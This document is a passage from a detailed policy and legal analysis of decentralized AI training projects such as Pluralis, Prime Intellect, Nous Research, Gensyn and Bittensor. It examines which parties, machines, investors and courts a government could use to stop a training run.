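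| Combination | Contributors | Trusted cluster only | Participants | Company's machines only | Participants, from updates the validator chose |
| Checking | Mostly prior approval | Trusted validators | Participants acting as witnesses | Software check on entry; monitoring | Validator |
| Checkpoints | Copied between contributors | Company's relay servers | Hugging Face, a model-sharing site | Company's machines and Amazon storage | Published by Covenant AI |
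| Payment | None; donated | Test ledger | Not clear | Score and ranking | Bittensor tokens |
| Settings and stopping | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Account that created the run | Pluralis | Covenant AI |
| Main source | Jaghouar and colleagues | Jaghouar and colleagues | Lidin and colleagues; Psyche's code | Avraham and colleagues | Lidin and colleagues |

In RL Swarm, each participant trained its own copy of a small model. The machines learned from each other's answers to problems and criticisms of those answers, but did not merge their weights. A program on Gensyn's test blockchain recorded identities and rounds. If Gensyn's servers had shut down, each participant would have kept a working model and lost only the exchange with others. RL Swarm therefore came closer to having no one in control than any run in the table, but only because it was not producing a single model.

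### One round, step by step

A single round of averaging in the Pluralis run shows how a procedure with no leader can still depend on one company. One example is a body stage with about 15 machines, four of them Pluralis's. Software processes called trainers send the machines text to process and carry the results from one stage to the next. In each step, the machines in a stage together process 2,048 samples, and then each adjusts its own copy of the weights. The copies gradually drift apart, so every 20 steps the machines average part of their weights, as follows.

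1. Each machine announces that it is ready, in a directory that the participating machines maintain jointly. It waits up to 40 seconds for the others.
2. Every machine sorts the list of names in the same order, so they all agree on the group without a leader.
3. Every machine copies the same 5% of its weights. The selection changes each round, and 20 rounds cover the whole stage.
4. The machines divide this 5% into slices and send each slice to a "reducer", a machine that does the averaging. **Only Pluralis's machines can be reducers.**
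5. The reducer calculates the average, giving more weight to machines that have processed more samples. If machine *i* sends the value *cᵢ* after processing *wᵢ* samples, the average is Σ*wᵢcᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*. A machine that goes silent for 30 seconds drops out of the calculation.
6. The reducer sends each machine the difference between the average and the value it sent, and the machine adds this difference to its current weight.
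7. If a reducer does not answer within 60 seconds, the machines keep their own values for that slice and carry on.

Suppose three machines send the values 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 for one weight, after processing 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 samples. The average weighted by samples is (100 + 200 + 800) / 4,000 = 0.275, so the reducer sends the first machine the difference, 0.175, to add to its weight. Training continues during the round, so if the first machine has meanwhile moved its weight from 0.10 to 0.11, it ends at 0.285. Replacing the weight with 0.275 would have erased that progress.

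New contributors join these rounds with *wᵢ* set to zero for their first 500 steps, roughly seven hours. They receive the average but don't affect it, because the checkpoint they started from is already out of date.

No one at Pluralis has to do anything during a round. Steps 1 to 3 need no central server, but steps 4 to 6 need Pluralis's machines. The training between rounds also needs them, because every batch of text has to pass through the head and the tail.

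### Which machines a run can lose

A machine is replaceable if the run continues without it and without anyone's permission, and essential if the run stops until the machine's owner brings it back.

Contributors' machines are nearly always replaceable. In the Pluralis run they left 607 times, and many left together around step 40,000. The model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Covenant-72B kept more participants active than it needed, so another could quickly replace one that left. INTELLECT-1 was more fragile because it was small, and losing four servers at once meant losing a third of the run.

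Most of the operators' machines can also be replaced, one at a time. Pluralis tested this by shutting down four of its own machines in one stage while they were averaging weights. Some weights were not averaged in that round, but later rounds were normal.

But no one could have replaced Pluralis, which owned these machines. If it had withdrawn all 8 head machines, no text could have entered the model, and the rules barred contributors from taking over that stage. The run's ability to survive the failure of individual machines would not have protected it from an order to stop, because such an order is addressed to a company or a person.

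Losing the Authorizer would have had a slower effect. Machines check each other's credentials without contacting it, so the run would have continued at first. As the credentials expired, contributors would have dropped out, and no new ones could have joined.

The equivalent in INTELLECT-2 was the trusted training cluster, the only place where the weights changed. Without the orchestrator, contributors would have had no new tasks, and Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this server and the discovery service were potential "single points of failure". INTELLECT-1 probably needed its master key-value store at all times, but contributors held complete copies of the model and did their own averaging, so they could more easily have set up a new store and resumed. Participants in Covenant-72B needed the validator's shared list of which updates to use, because their copies of the model would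 otherwise have diverged. Whether someone else could have stepped in as validator depends on Bittensor's rules.

Outside companies supplied some essential parts of these training runs. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company that also protected the INTELLECT-2 servers. Pluralis stored its checkpoints with Amazon. A government could put pressure on these suppliers without finding any contributors, although a project could switch suppliers more easily than it could replace its operator.

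### Prime Intellect goes back to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its most recent INTELLECT model in the conventional way, on a single cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of the training, including many side experiments, took place over two months on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The cluster's 64 servers had links of 400 gigabits per second, at least a hundred times the capacity available between INTELLECT-1's servers. For INTELLECT-3 the company used Slurm, the standard software for scheduling jobs on a cluster. In 2025 it had compared its INTELLECT-2 protocol to a decentralized version of Slurm.

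Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 by further training GLM-4.5-Air, a base model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released, which improved its reasoning, coding and tool use. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token, and Prime Intellect has published the weights.

Prime Intellect did not have to use a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. Its software separates the machines that generate attempts from those that train the model, and Senghaas and colleagues note that the generating machines could be spread over several clusters. But they do not present INTELLECT-3 as an experiment in decentralization, and the 512 GPUs came as one pool, which the company's engineers configured and monitored.

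Outsiders still contribute, but by supplying tasks. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public registry where anyone can publish an "environment", a set of problems and a program that scores a model's answers. INTELLECT-3 trained on environments from the hub. The company also operates Prime Sandboxes, a cloud service that runs code written by models in isolation so that the code can't do damage. More than 4,000 sandboxes ran at once while INTELLECT-3 trained on programming problems. When Prime Intellect raised money in 2026, SiliconANGLE described its business as an AI training platform.

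This makes the company a weaker example of AI beyond government control. Even if INTELLECT-1 would have been harder to stop, a government that wanted to stop a run like INTELLECT-3 would have to deal with only one company and one cluster. The company also has more to lose by ignoring an order, because its hosting business has customers, contracts and servers that it wants to keep.

Nous Research, by contrast, has moved toward decentralized training. It says Hermes 4.3 is its first production model to be further trained entirely on Psyche. The machines were in data centers and communicated over the open internet. Hermes 4.3 also started from a finished base model, which had 36 billion parameters, but its training on Psyche shows that interest in decentralized methods has not simply faded.

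### Are the central parts only scaffolding?

The projects' best reply is that their central servers are temporary and that they will remove them as the technology matures. Jaghouar and colleagues said in 2025 that they planned to replace INTELLECT-2's orchestrator and discovery service with a directory that the participants would maintain jointly. Avraham and colleagues concede that the Pluralis run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes" but say that their general goal is a protocol with no central orchestration.

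In the Pluralis run, the trainers carried every batch from stage to stage. Four months later, the company tested a new design on a 13-billion-parameter model, which it trained on only 62 billion tokens. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* explains that machines now pass their results directly to machines in the next stage, so training no longer needs the trainers.

The same redesign also made the way machines find each other and track progress more centralized. In the earlier run, they did this through the jointly maintained directory, which Pluralis had built with a leaderless system in mind. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* shows that by November 2026 a central "Metadata Store" had taken over these jobs, on infrastructure that Pluralis owns. Each machine signs its own entries, which should prevent Pluralis from forging them. Pluralis could still refuse to store or share the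 entries, and a machine that cannot find its neighbors cannot take part.

Prime Intellect trained its next model on a single cluster, so that model did not need the peer-to-peer replacement the company had planned. Psyche had moved more of its coordination to a blockchain than any other project except perhaps Covenant, but its largest run, Consilience, did not let strangers join.

Engineers also had good reasons for the central parts, and those reasons still apply. Relay servers hid contributors' addresses from attackers, and Pluralis's reducers protected the average from unreliable machines. INTELLECT-2's trusted cluster meant that strangers did not have to be trusted with the weights. These parts do for an open run what approving contributors in advance did for INTELLECT-1. Removing them would require a way to prove, with little computation, that a stranger has trained honestly, comparable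 to the fingerprint test for generated text. Covenant's scoring system is a step in that direction, since it let strangers alter a large model without individual approval, but it made the validator more important.

A run without an operator may still be possible. In some runs, contributors already average weights, copy checkpoints or route work without a central server, and a project could try to combine these methods. None of the six cases here combined them for a shared model that was open to strangers.

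Pluralis wrote in its May 2026 overview that if a government suddenly revoked contracts for cloud GPUs, training should "continue at reduced throughput rather than halt". This test bears directly on jurisdiction, and the Pluralis-8B run, which was under way that month, could not have passed it. The model's head and tail ran on cloud machines that Pluralis operated, and without them the contributors would have had only the middle of the model.

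## Who controls the Bittensor network

Bittensor comes closer than the other projects to having no one in charge. Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-weight model there, but it was one of many operators on a network it did not own, and the network kept running after the company left in April 2026. If nobody controls Bittensor, a court could summon every operator and still have no one to address about the network itself.

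### How the network pays for work

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to apply the mechanics of Bitcoin to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Just as Bitcoin pays new coins to the owners of computers that process its transactions, Bittensor pays its own coin, TAO, to people who do something useful for AI, such as training a model or supplying GPUs.

The network divides this work among subnets. It had 128 in April 2026, according to BlockEden's *The First AI-Crypto ETF Race* (2026). A subnet's operator, also called its owner, sets the task. Miners do the work, and validators test it and score each miner. A formula called Yuma Consensus combines the scores to determine what each miner earns, giving more weight to validators with more TAO behind them. TAO holders can lend their coins' weight to a validator, which is called staking.

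Another party could therefore have taken over as validator in the Covenant run if it had enough stake, working scoring software, and the participants' agreement to follow its list of updates.

Miners earn mostly newly created TAO, known as emissions. Grayscale's *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* explains that the network created about 7,200 TAO a day until December 2025, when the rate was due to fall by half. At $290 each, roughly the price in early April 2026, 3,600 TAO a day is worth about $1 million. BlockEden cites an estimate that customers bring in only $3 million to $15 million a year. Anyone who can change the rules for emissions therefore has power over every subnet.

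Those rules changed in December 2025. A subnet's share of emissions now depends on how much TAO flows into or out of it as people buy and sell its token, called alpha. A large holder who sells alpha therefore reduces the subnet's share without giving anyone an order.

### Who writes the blocks

Bittensor uses Proof of Authority, a system in which only approved computers can add blocks (batches of transactions) to the blockchain, whereas anyone with the hardware can compete to add blocks to Bitcoin. In a roadmap from early 2026, Bittensor's developers acknowledge that the Opentensor Foundation, which maintains the network, directly controls block production. They call Bittensor "an operationally centralized project" on its way to full decentralization. They plan to let TAO holders elect the block producers, but first they have to work out how to pay them and how to keep pending transactions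 secret without one trusted key holder. In April 2026 the roadmap still listed the change as future work.

The validators that score miners are a different group from the machines that write blocks. TAO Synergies, a New York company that holds TAO, attached its *Staking & Delegation Technology Services Agreement* (2025) to its annual report. The agreement names Yuma Validator, LLC as the operator of "one or more validator nodes". Yuma is a Delaware company with an office in Connecticut, so US courts can easily summon it. It can affect which miners earn TAO, but it cannot write blocks unless the Foundation approves its machines to do so.

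Companies that sell TAO investments describe the network differently. Grayscale, whose trust holds TAO, calls Bittensor "a decentralized network of computers". The developers' account is better evidence of who controls the network, because they run it and have nothing to gain from calling it centralized.

### Who can change the rules

The developers change Bittensor through sudo, an all-powerful blockchain account that can replace the network's program. Three people, known as the Triumvirate, control sudo through a multisig, an account that requires signatures from any two of them to approve a change. Bittensor's *Governance* page describes their keys as Opentensor Foundation keys, and according to the roadmap, the Foundation appointed the members.

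The Triumvirate has more power than Bitcoin's developers. Each Bitcoin node operator decides whether to install an update, whereas a Bittensor upgrade goes onto the blockchain itself and takes effect for everyone at once.

According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), the Triumvirate's proposals also needed approval from more than half of a Senate of validators backed by large amounts of TAO. The developers have since removed the Senate's voting system, and in mid-2026 the network had no on-chain voting. The Foundation also has some say over which subnets can exist. *Bittensor Reinstates Subnet Registration and Deregistration*, from TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the network, reports that the Foundation restarted the process by which new subnets replace weak ones.

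### The halt of July 2024

On 2 July 2024 the Foundation stopped the whole network in response to a theft. According to the Foundation's timeline in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), a thief began emptying users' wallets at 7:06 p.m. UTC, and the Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which it called "safe mode". Other computers could no longer connect to the blockchain, so nobody could make a transaction.

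Someone had uploaded a doctored version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and it sent users' private keys to the thief. The blockchain had not failed. The Foundation removed the file and reviewed its code before reopening.

Protos' *‘Decentralized’ AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack* reports that Ala Shaabana, Steeves's co-founder, confirmed the halt on X. The project first said that the halt would last at least 24 hours. ChainCatcher's *A mechanism is being established to ensure the safety of funds* (2024) reports that the Opentensor Foundation was still working to restore normal operation on 5 July, so the halt lasted more than two days. The exact end date is unclear. The Foundation later announced in an undated notice that it would "fully open" the network in less than an hour.

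The strongest evidence that someone controls Bittensor is that the Foundation halted the network in 2024 to stop a thief, and did so openly and described how. The halt took 15 minutes and required no vote of TAO holders. The Foundation could do the same to comply with a court order. It still controlled block production in early 2026, so it probably kept this ability at least until then.

The theft also led to a conventional lawsuit, *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. JustM2J, which had acquired the victims' claims, accuses two former Opentensor developers and a rejected Opentensor job applicant of taking about 61,800 TAO from 32 wallets between May and July 2024. The defendants contest the claims, which remain allegations.

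The plaintiff could identify the defendants, who it said lived in California, New York and Missouri. It also alleged that only six people had the key for publishing Bittensor's software on PyPI. The defendants from New York and Missouri objected that they lacked sufficient ties to California. Their objection is about which US court should try them, since each can be sued in their home state.

In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to freeze the accounts that had received the stolen coins. The plaintiff had waited months to ask and had not notified the defendants, and some of the accounts pooled many customers' money. But the judge partly granted the plaintiff's request to get evidence early from cryptocurrency exchanges. In November the judge let the wiretapping claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves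 Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025). The Foundation had hired an investigator and contacted law enforcement after the theft, so the people who run Bittensor also turn to governments when they need help.

### Covenant AI leaves

By spring 2026 Covenant AI was Bittensor's best-known developer. It ran three subnets, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. Templar trained models from scratch, Basilica supplied computing power, and Grail did further training on finished models. On 9 April Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor.

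Dare charged that Bittensor only pretends to have no controller. As quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he wrote that Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and makes changes whenever he chooses. He also made four specific allegations, and Steeves answered each the next day. The table draws on The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) and on TAO Daily.

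| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his alpha in the subnets because they were not running | Steeves sold alpha, which lowers a subnet's share of emissions. Nobody has proved that he also used a special power |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | Steeves admits a temporary restriction |
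| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure on his own authority | He did not know what this meant. Dare had deprecated his own channel | Disputed |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Steeves admits the sales. Their size and purpose are disputed |

Steeves's answer on emissions is plausible. He said that the three subnets were on "near 100% burn code", meaning they were destroying almost all of the rewards meant for miners. Selling a subnet's alpha requires no special privilege. But because the rules let a rich founder cut a subnet's income by selling, he could put real pressure on an operator without using sudo.

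Dare had his own financial interest in the dispute. Within hours of his announcement, he sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, then worth roughly $10 million. TAO fell 15% in two hours, and many people who had bought into his subnets saw him as the one who had betrayed them. The owner of another subnet, who goes by Fish, said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and given them to Dare for free.

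The charge that matters most to a court is that one man controls the Triumvirate, and none of this bears on it. The Block noted that Steeves did not respond to that charge. On the day Dare left, a new website called Tao Papers published what it said were internal documents from whistleblowers. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the site's main claim was that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers added their signatures within minutes.

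That figure is only an allegation. The blockchain publicly records which keys signed each upgrade and when, but not who used the keys or whether the signers had discussed the upgrade privately beforehand. A court could find that out by questioning the signers under oath.

Any two of the three people chosen by the Foundation can change the network for everyone, according to material published by Bittensor's own developers.

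### What changed afterwards

Covenant AI's departure left three subnets without the team that had run them. Steeves presented this as progress, predicting "the first subnets on Bittensor that run headless and as true commodities". He proposed that control of a subnet should go to whoever locks up its tokens for longest. Investors could then see when an owner was preparing to leave and back another team.

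The developers called the measure of this commitment "conviction". According to BlockEden's blog, a weak source, the network would apply it first to the three subnets that Covenant AI had left. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in spring 2026 that a rival could take over a subnet more than a year old once conviction there reached 10%. Holders could start building conviction immediately, but no takeover could happen until the developers sent another sudo transaction. The system was meant to let communities choose their own operators, but switching it on required the Triumvirate's keys. It is unclear whether the developers have sent the transaction, or who now runs the three subnets.

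The Foundation had promised to share its power over the network long before the dispute. The Opentensor Foundation (2023) listed "Sudo Decentralization" as an aim in its roadmap for 2023 and 2024. The redesign described in TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* was under discussion in February 2026, two months before Dare left. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on 3 August, sets out how the new system would work:

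1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two votes in favor send the change forward, and otherwise it fails.
3. Up to 32 reviewers, drawn from leading subnet owners and holders of large stakes, then have 24 hours to vote. Votes against can extend this to two days.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it. If 75% vote in favor, it takes effect at once.

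With all 32 seats filled, 17 people would have to vote against a change within two days to stop it. The early 2026 roadmap put tighter limits on the Triumvirate. The reviewers sat in two groups of 16, and a majority of either group, nine people, could cancel a change. Each group could also replace one member of the Triumvirate every six months. In the August version, replacing a member takes the same process as any other change, so two of the three current members would have to agree.

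None of this was in effect when the developers updated the plan. Taostats' *Governance* (2026), a page on a site that tracks the network, noted in June that the code was unfinished. It is unclear whether the developers launched the system in the autumn. The second vote would not limit the Triumvirate until the developers fill the reviewers' seats.

### Whom an order could name

The right person for a court to name depends on what it wants to stop. For a single training run, the right person is the subnet's operator, such as Covenant AI for Covenant-72B. If a subnet had no operator, as Steeves imagines, a court could still turn to the validators that score the miners, including companies like Yuma, but it might have to deal with several of them.

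The 2024 halt suggests that the Opentensor Foundation controls the network as a whole. A court order closing the whole network to reach one subnet would stop transactions on all 128. Which court could issue that order depends on where the Foundation is incorporated and where its staff work, and the network's governance pages give neither.

An order to change the software, for example to remove one subnet, would have to bind the Foundation or at least two of the three key holders it appointed, since any two can make a change without the third. The governance pages do not name the key holders, so a court might first have to order the Foundation to identify them. If two of them live in countries that will not cooperate, an order to the third would achieve little.

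Steeves is the most attractive target for an order but also the least certain, because treating him as the network's real controller would depend on Dare's unproven claim about the Triumvirate. A court could avoid that dispute by addressing the Foundation instead, since its control of the blocks and its choice of key holders are on record.

These options would narrow if the Foundation carried out its plans. Once TAO holders elected the block producers, the Foundation could no longer shut down the network alone. Under the new voting system, the Triumvirate could still refuse any change, but 17 reviewers could block a change that a court had ordered it to make.

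## Investors and token issuers

Even when contributors donate their machines, somebody has to pay the engineers and rent the servers that a training run needs. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Gensyn and Pluralis have all taken money from venture capital firms, most of them American, so a government could find funders to press. The strongest version of the jurisdiction claim, which requires that there be none, is therefore false for all four. It is less clear that pressing these firms would achieve much.

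### Where the money came from

Prime Intellect raised the largest single round. Axios (2026) reported in July that the company had raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation. Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm, led the round, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined. Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* also lists individual investors, including Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare. *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the company had raised $5.5 million in April 2024. Sacra, which researches private companies, adds a $15 million round led by Founders Fund in February 2025.

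Nous Research raised about $20 million in its early rounds, according to The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project*. The cryptocurrency investor Paradigm then supplied almost all of a $50 million round. Schwartz's *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (2025) called this Paradigm's largest bet on combining AI and crypto. Nous raised another $90 million in October 2026. Dina's *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund among the investors. Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Robot Ventures led the round and that the investors included 1789 Capital, where the US president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

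Gensyn's main backer is a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the Californian firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to The Block, a16z crypto led rounds in 2023 and 2025. CoinFund led an earlier round, according to a profile of Gensyn's token by the exchange Binance (2026). CoinFund also led the funding of Pluralis, together with Union Square Ventures; both are New York firms (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*).

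| Project | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Lead investor's country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | April 2024 | $5.5 million | CoinFund and Distributed Global | United States | Rowe |
| Prime Intellect | February 2025 | $15 million | Founders Fund | United States | Sacra |
| Prime Intellect | July 2026 | $130 million | Radical Ventures | Canada | Axios |
| Nous Research | April 2025 | $50 million | Paradigm | United States | Schwartz |
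| Nous Research | October 2026 | $90 million | Robot Ventures | United States | Cadena 3 |
| Gensyn | March 2022 | $6.5 million | CoinFund | United States | Binance |
| Gensyn | June 2023 | $43 million | a16z crypto | United States | Binance |
| Gensyn | October 2025 | $16.7 million | a16z crypto | United States | The Block |
| Pluralis | March 2025 | $7.6 million | CoinFund and Union Square Ventures | United States | Weiss |

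American firms led every round in the table except one. CoinFund has backed three of the four projects, while Nvidia, Menlo Ventures and Union Square Ventures have each backed two. A US agency could therefore learn a good deal about who owns and runs these projects from a few subpoenas.

### What the investors bought

These investors bought shares, claims on a token, or often both. Pluralis sold shares with a warrant that entitles the investors to tokens if the company ever issues any. The $1 billion valuation of Nous Research in 2025 was for a token that did not exist. The company had not decided whether to pay contributors in its own token or in the existing currency of the Solana blockchain. A share normally carries a vote in the company, whereas a token carries only the rights its issuer wrote into a contract or program.

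The largest funding rounds paid mostly for ordinary software businesses. David Katz of Radical Ventures explained the investment in Prime Intellect as a bet on companies training specialized models with their own data, and did not mention decentralized training. Nous Research will spend its $90 million on a business version of Hermes, its software agent. Pluralis had no product when it raised its money, so its investors were paying for research on decentralized training. It raised about a seventeenth of what Prime Intellect raised in July 2026.

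### Raising money from the public

The Gensyn Foundation also sold tokens directly to the public. In December 2025 it offered 300 million tokens, 3% of the total supply, in an online auction with a minimum bid of $100. The auction capped the valuation at $1 billion, or 10 cents a token, so it could have raised at most $30 million. The Block reports that buyers committed $16.14 million and the foundation kept $11.7 million after refunds. If it sold all 300 million tokens, the average price was about 4 cents.

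The token began trading on 29 April 2026, with about 13% of the supply in circulation. Binance listed it in May with a label for young, volatile tokens, according to OneKey's *Binance to List Gensyn (AIGENSYN) and Apply a Seed Tag* (2026). People who buy on an exchange generally pay an earlier holder, not the foundation. Listings therefore help a project mainly by making its token easier to sell, which raises the value of the tokens it still holds.

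Bittensor has no shares, so investors buy its coin, TAO, instead. Grayscale's trust and the listed company TAO Synergies both hold TAO for their own investors. Their demand supports the price of the coins that miners earn, though they do not fund the network the way Paradigm funded Nous Research. If large holders sold and the price halved, miners would receive the same number of coins, worth half as much.

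### What the law can do through an investor

Shareholders can lose what they invested, but they are normally not liable for the company's debts or offenses unless they took part themselves or used the company as a sham.

Investors have less protection if a project has no company. In November 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a token buyer to sue over Lido, a cryptocurrency service that its token holders governed by voting. The judge found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership and that Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz were partners in it, because the buyer alleged that they had helped to run it. He dismissed the case against Robot Ventures, whose alleged role was too slight. All three firms have since invested in Nous Research or Gensyn. Although this was an early ruling on unproven allegations, it gives them a strong reason to insist on a company. A project with no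 legal entity, as the strongest version of the claim requires, would find it harder to attract them.

Investors in an ordinary company still have some influence over it. The lead investor in a venture round often receives a board seat and a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company or issuing a new class of shares. These rights are more useful for blocking decisions than for forcing them. A single director cannot order the engineers to stop a training run, and directors owe their duties to the company, not to the firm that appointed them. None of the four projects has announced which investors hold board seats or vetoes.

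Disclosure rules can fill some of these gaps. On Form D, the notice of a private share sale, a company must name its directors and senior officers and give the number of investors, but need not name them. Prime Intellect's notice of 1 July 2026 recorded a sale of $82.5 million. A week later the company announced $130 million in funding, so some of the money may have arrived at another time. American securities law also forbids misleading investors. A company that told investors it had stopped a training run when it had not could face a fraud case, but securities law would not have required it to stop the run.

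A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 also bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must notify the Treasury if the company's models exceed 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³, so an American who invested in a Chinese company to develop the same model would have had to report it. The rule could apply if a project moved to China or came under Chinese ownership, but a project would not trigger it simply by moving to the Cayman Islands. It does not restrict investments in companies like Nous Research and Prime Intellect.

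### The European white-paper rule

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires a white paper that describes a token and its risks and identifies who is responsible for it.

1. **Classify the token.** MiCA has separate rules for tokens that track a currency or another asset. Conventus Law explains that everything else, including Bitcoin, falls into a residual category. Gensyn's token and TAO probably belong there.
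2. **Look for a trigger.** A white paper is necessary when someone offers the token to the public in the EU or seeks to have it traded on an EU platform. MiCA exempts some offers, including small ones and those limited to professional investors.
3. **Find the responsible party.** This is whoever makes the offer or seeks the listing. If a trading platform lists a token on its own initiative and no white paper exists, the duty falls on the platform.
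4. **Write the paper.** The responsible party must give its name, legal form, registered address and head office, then describe the project, the technology and the risks.
5. **Notify a national regulator.** The regulator does not approve the paper. The law firm Paul Hastings puts the wait before it takes effect at 20 working days, which the regulator can extend.
6. **Publish it and keep it current.** The blockchain project Katana, according to Katana's *MiCa Whitepaper* (2026), notified the Central Bank of Ireland in November 2025, published in January 2026 and issued amendments in March. If a paper misleads buyers, they can sue the party behind it and its managers.

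The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) keeps a public register of the papers that shows who filed each one. A token without a paper can lose its EU exchange listings. Platforms have until the end of 2027 to arrange papers for tokens that were trading in the EU before 30 December 2024, probably including TAO.

The rule is hardest to apply to a token that has no identifiable issuer. Under one of MiCA's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its binding articles, such tokens fall outside the white-paper chapter, but companies that provide services for them, such as exchanges, remain subject to the regulation. Read literally, the recital would let an exchange list Bitcoin without a white paper. But Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that in the first draft of MiCA, "issuer" meant anyone who offered a token or sought to have it traded. Under that definition, an exchange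 that listed Bitcoin on its own initiative might have counted as the issuer, and the exemption would have covered only tokens that nobody was offering or listing.

Exchanges have found a practical way around the problem. For Bitcoin and other older tokens, Revolut, a financial technology company, gives its European customers white papers written by third parties, which it found through ESMA's register. It accepts no liability for their contents. By contrast, Revolut's *TREE (TREE) Token White Paper* makes the operator of the trading platform solely responsible for the text.

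The same could happen with TAO. It is debatable whether the Opentensor Foundation is its issuer, since a program creates the coins but the Foundation chose the people who can change the program. Either way, an exchange or another company could file a white paper for EU customers. The rule therefore guarantees that a regulator will find a responsible party for a listed token, but that party may have no connection with the people who train models. Gensyn's token is a simpler case, because a foundation with a name and an address sold it. The rule also covers only what buyers learn about the token, so it would not limit what a project with an accurate white paper could train.

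### Would a project that has its money have to stop?

If the US government wanted to stop a training run at Nous Research and began with Paradigm, it could demand documents, which might identify the people in charge and the suppliers. With suitable legal authority, it could also forbid Paradigm to invest again or make it sell its stake. Neither step would make Nous Research return the $50 million, because a company owns the money it receives for its shares. A sale would only pass Paradigm's votes to someone else. If the government could make Paradigm vote to end the run, it could probably order Nous Research to end it, which would be simpler.

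An investor is more useful as a source of information when the project is hard to find. Pluralis's place of incorporation is unclear from the public record, but CoinFund and Union Square Ventures signed contracts with a legal entity and presumably know its name, its address and who signs for it. A court in New York could order them to produce the contracts.

Cutting off future investment would hurt some projects much more than others. Prime Intellect says its annualized revenue exceeds $100 million, and Cadena 3 puts Nous Research's at about $36 million in September 2026. Both could probably keep operating for a while without new investors, depending on their costs. If Pluralis has only its $7.6 million, it would run short much sooner, though probably not before finishing a six-week run like its 2026 one.

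Nvidia has more power over these companies as a supplier than as a shareholder, because every run described here whose hardware is known relied on its chips. A government could use that dependence by restricting chip sales, whether or not Nvidia owned any shares, but chips that contributors already have would keep working.

Token rewards are different because the money arrives continuously. If the United States barred its funds from holding TAO, or if exchanges dropped it, the price would probably fall and miners with high costs might leave. The effect on any one subnet is hard to predict, and trading could move to other countries. The network would probably keep running, as it did when TAO's price dropped after Covenant AI left.

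## What a home state can order, and what moving abroad changes

A government trying to stop a training run would normally start with the company and the people who run it, because acting through investors would be slow and uncertain. To order them to stop, it would need a court with authority over them and a law that allows the order. American courts clearly have authority over Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Gensyn, Inc. The legal basis for an order is much weaker, because most AI statutes apply only to models far larger than any these projects have trained.

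### When a court has authority

The US Supreme Court set the main rule for companies in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). A court can hear every kind of claim against a corporation only where the corporation is "at home", normally the state that incorporated it and the state of its principal place of business. The Court had described the principal place of business in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) as the "nerve center" from which senior managers direct the company. In *Daimler*, twenty-two residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary helped the military government of 1976 to 1983 to kidnap, torture and kill workers. California accounted for about 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales, and the Court held that this was not enough to make the company at home there.

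Prime Intellect is therefore at home in California, and Nous Research in Delaware. Courts in other states can hear only claims connected to what either company did there.

Courts can also hear claims against anyone who lives in their state, and a country can keep authority over citizens who move abroad. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, moved to France in the 1920s, and prosecutors later wanted him as a witness in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. He ignored two subpoenas that an American consul served on him in Paris. A court in Washington fined him $30,000 for each subpoena and took the money from his property in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932, and federal courts can still summon US nationals who live abroad.

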